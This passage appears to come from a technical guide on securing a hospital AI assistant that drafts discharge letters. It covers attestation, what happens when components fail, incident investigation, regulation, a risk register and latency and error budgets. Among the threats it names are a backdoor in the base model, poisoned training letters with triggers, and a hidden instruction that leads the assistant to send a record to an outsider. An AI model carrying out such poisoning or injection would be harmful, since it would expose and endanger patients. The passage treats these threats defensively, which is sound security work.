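The service should stop an action if the failed control was the only one protecting against an irreversible harm. Otherwise it can continue in a reduced mode, as long as the doctor can see that something is missing.

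Duddu and colleagues chose a strict rule for KNOX. If the TEE can't attest an action, the system does not carry it out and records that it stopped. This is right for mailing a letter, but a hospital might allow a search of the guidelines to run without an attestation.

The effect of an attestation service outage depends on how the client checks that an attestation is recent. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) lists three methods from RFC 9334: timestamps, nonces, and epoch identifiers (markers for the current time period). If the client requires a new nonce for every session, an outage immediately blocks all new sessions. If it accepts timestamps up to four hours old, the wards can keep working, but a machine that the company withdraws at noon may keep receiving records until four o'clock. The hospital should choose this limit before an outage.

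Other failures call for different responses:

- If the key service fails, running machines can continue, but nobody should restart them.
- If the dose checker fails, the assistant should stop drafting. It can still show the doctor the drug list from the record, and the doctor writes the letter.
- If the mail server fails, drafting can continue, and staff phone the family doctor in urgent cases.
- If safety signals fail, the service can run for a day with a lower limit on letters per account.
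- If someone may have broken into the TEE, the whole service has to stop, because every new record would be exposed.

The company should switch off each component in a planned drill and check that the service responds as intended.

### Investigating without reading the letters

Suppose a family doctor reports that a letter lists ten times the correct dose. The company isn't allowed to read the letter, but the hospital can pass on the configuration hash C, the guideline version and the filter results, all of which the TEE signed. The company then withdraws the release record. The key service stops giving keys to machines with that configuration, and the hospitals' clients stop sending patient records to those machines. Going back to the previous release is safe only if that release doesn't have the same fault. If the fault is a backdoor in the base model, the previous release would have it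 too.

Meanwhile, the hospital compares the signed draft with the final letter to find out whether the assistant or a doctor wrote the dose. It searches its own copies for letters with the same drug and configuration, and contacts those patients first.

To help the company find the cause, the hospital invents a patient with the same illnesses and drugs. If the assistant makes the same mistake, the company's engineers can study it without seeing a real record. If it doesn't, the fictional record lacks some detail that matters, and hospital staff have to add details one at a time until the error appears. The fictional record then becomes part of the test set.

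The investigation depends on records that survive a restart and that nobody can edit without detection. KNOX numbers its entries and chains their hashes, much as Atlas chains the records of training steps, so one hardware signature on the last hash protects every entry. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* suggests that each entry also refer to the attestation valid at the time. An investigator can then trace a letter back to the machine that produced it and the person who authorised it. The TEE should encrypt the entries with the hospital's key and export them regularly, because its memory is lost when it shuts down.

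### What law and official guidance ask for

The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, is voluntary. According to Bicakci, its practices include documentation, ongoing monitoring and incident response. The release record, the nightly guideline test and the drills would provide evidence of all three.

According to Scaramuzza and colleagues, the EU AI Act classifies many industrial uses of AI as high-risk and requires evidence of transparency, robustness and human oversight. The company should ask a lawyer whether its assistant counts as high-risk.

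Duddu and colleagues focus on the Act's regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test systems under an authority's supervision. Article 57 requires the authority to provide written proof of the activities and an exit report, and Article 78 requires it to protect confidential information. In their abstract, they say that regulations require companies to use such a sandbox, but in their background section they say only that Article 57 obliges each member state to set one up. They note that the rules don't prescribe any technical mechanism. An attested test result could therefore support a company's case, but these articles don't require one.

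Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) coded public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for *Unmitigated?* and estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 do not publicly acknowledge any AI risk. A company may manage a risk without mentioning it, so the estimate does not show how many are unprepared. Saeri and colleagues recommend that companies state which risks they face and which measures address each one.

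### The complete hospital assistant

The table below does this for the hospital assistant. It extends the first risk register with the evidence that a reviewer should ask to see:

| Risk | Control | Evidence | Owner | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud administrator reads records | Attested TEE on CPU and GPU | Attestations; fault tests in which the client refused | Company's platform lead | Physical attacks and side channels |
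| Thief steals the adapter | Key release only for a current release record | Key log that matches the restarts | Head of the key service | Theft from a running machine |
| Program leaks records to the company | Code review and reproducible build | Auditor's identical build | Hospital's security officer | Leak that reviewers overlook |
| Forged training letters | Limits per source, sampling, tests | Signed test results for this adapter | Company's data lead | Trigger that no test contains |
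| Altered guideline | Second approver; signed, numbered index | Approval records; nightly test | Hospital's chief pharmacist | Error that both people accept |
| Hidden instruction sends a record to an outsider | Fixed plan and recipient rule outside the model | Hash of the rules; results of staged attacks | Company's mail tool lead | False address in the register |
| Invented dose | Dose checker and doctor's approval | Measured error rates, separately and together | Hospital's medical director | Errors that both miss |
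| Letter about the wrong Maria Schmidt | Address from the patient number; check in the client | Tests with patients who share a name | Hospital's records manager | Outdated address |
| Employee forges letters | Counts per account and safety signal | Share of staged frauds detected | Hospital's security officer | Slow fraud |
| A control fails unnoticed | Service stops or shows a reduced mode | Results of the drills | Company's service manager | Late letters |

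All these controls take time. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports an average of 1.16 seconds for attesting a CPU and GPU together. The other measured times in this latency budget come from tests of the filter, the leak monitor, the tool policy and the disclosure log, all on different machines:

| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Attest CPU and GPU (once per session) | 1.2 s | *EnclaveX* |
| Find guidelines | 0.3 s | Assumed |
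| Write 500 tokens at 50 per second | 10 s | Assumed |
| Compare doses by fixed rules | 0.1 s | Assumed |
| Filter harmful content | 0.5 s | Jin and colleagues |
| Check for protected items | 8.6 s | Trusted Model Environment |
| Sign the draft and verify the signature | 0.1 s | Jin and colleagues |
| **Total before the doctor sees the draft** | **about 21 s** | |
| Check the tool rules and log the disclosure (after approval) | 0.1 s | Omega and CORDE |

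Twenty-one seconds is acceptable for a letter that a doctor must then read. The company can save the most time by speeding up the check for protected items. Leaving out signatures or rule checks would save almost none. The time budget is only a starting point, because Jin and colleagues called their filter model through an outside service, and a busy GPU can add 20 seconds of waiting. The company should measure how long the slowest 1% of letters take under full load and base its time limits on that.

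The combined error rate also needs measuring. Suppose, as before, that 100 of a day's 100,000 letters contain a serious error and the dose checker misses ten of them. A doctor reads every letter before approving it, and doctors catch 80% of errors. It is tempting to conclude that two of the ten remain, but the correct number is

10 · P(doctor misses the error, given that the checker missed it).

Two errors remain only if the checker and the doctors fail independently. If the doctors miss exactly the errors that the checker misses, all ten remain. The 18 flagged errors that reviewers overlook in the earlier example are additional.

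Some overlap is likely because the checker and the doctor compare the letter with the same record, so a dose that is wrong in the record can get past both. A doctor may also read less carefully when the checker has raised no alarm. The company can measure the overlap by putting errors that the checker is known to miss into letters about fictional patients and counting how many the doctors catch. If they catch 12 of 30, about six of the ten daily errors would remain. The company could reduce that number by adding a check that uses different information, such as the usual dose range in a drug reference.
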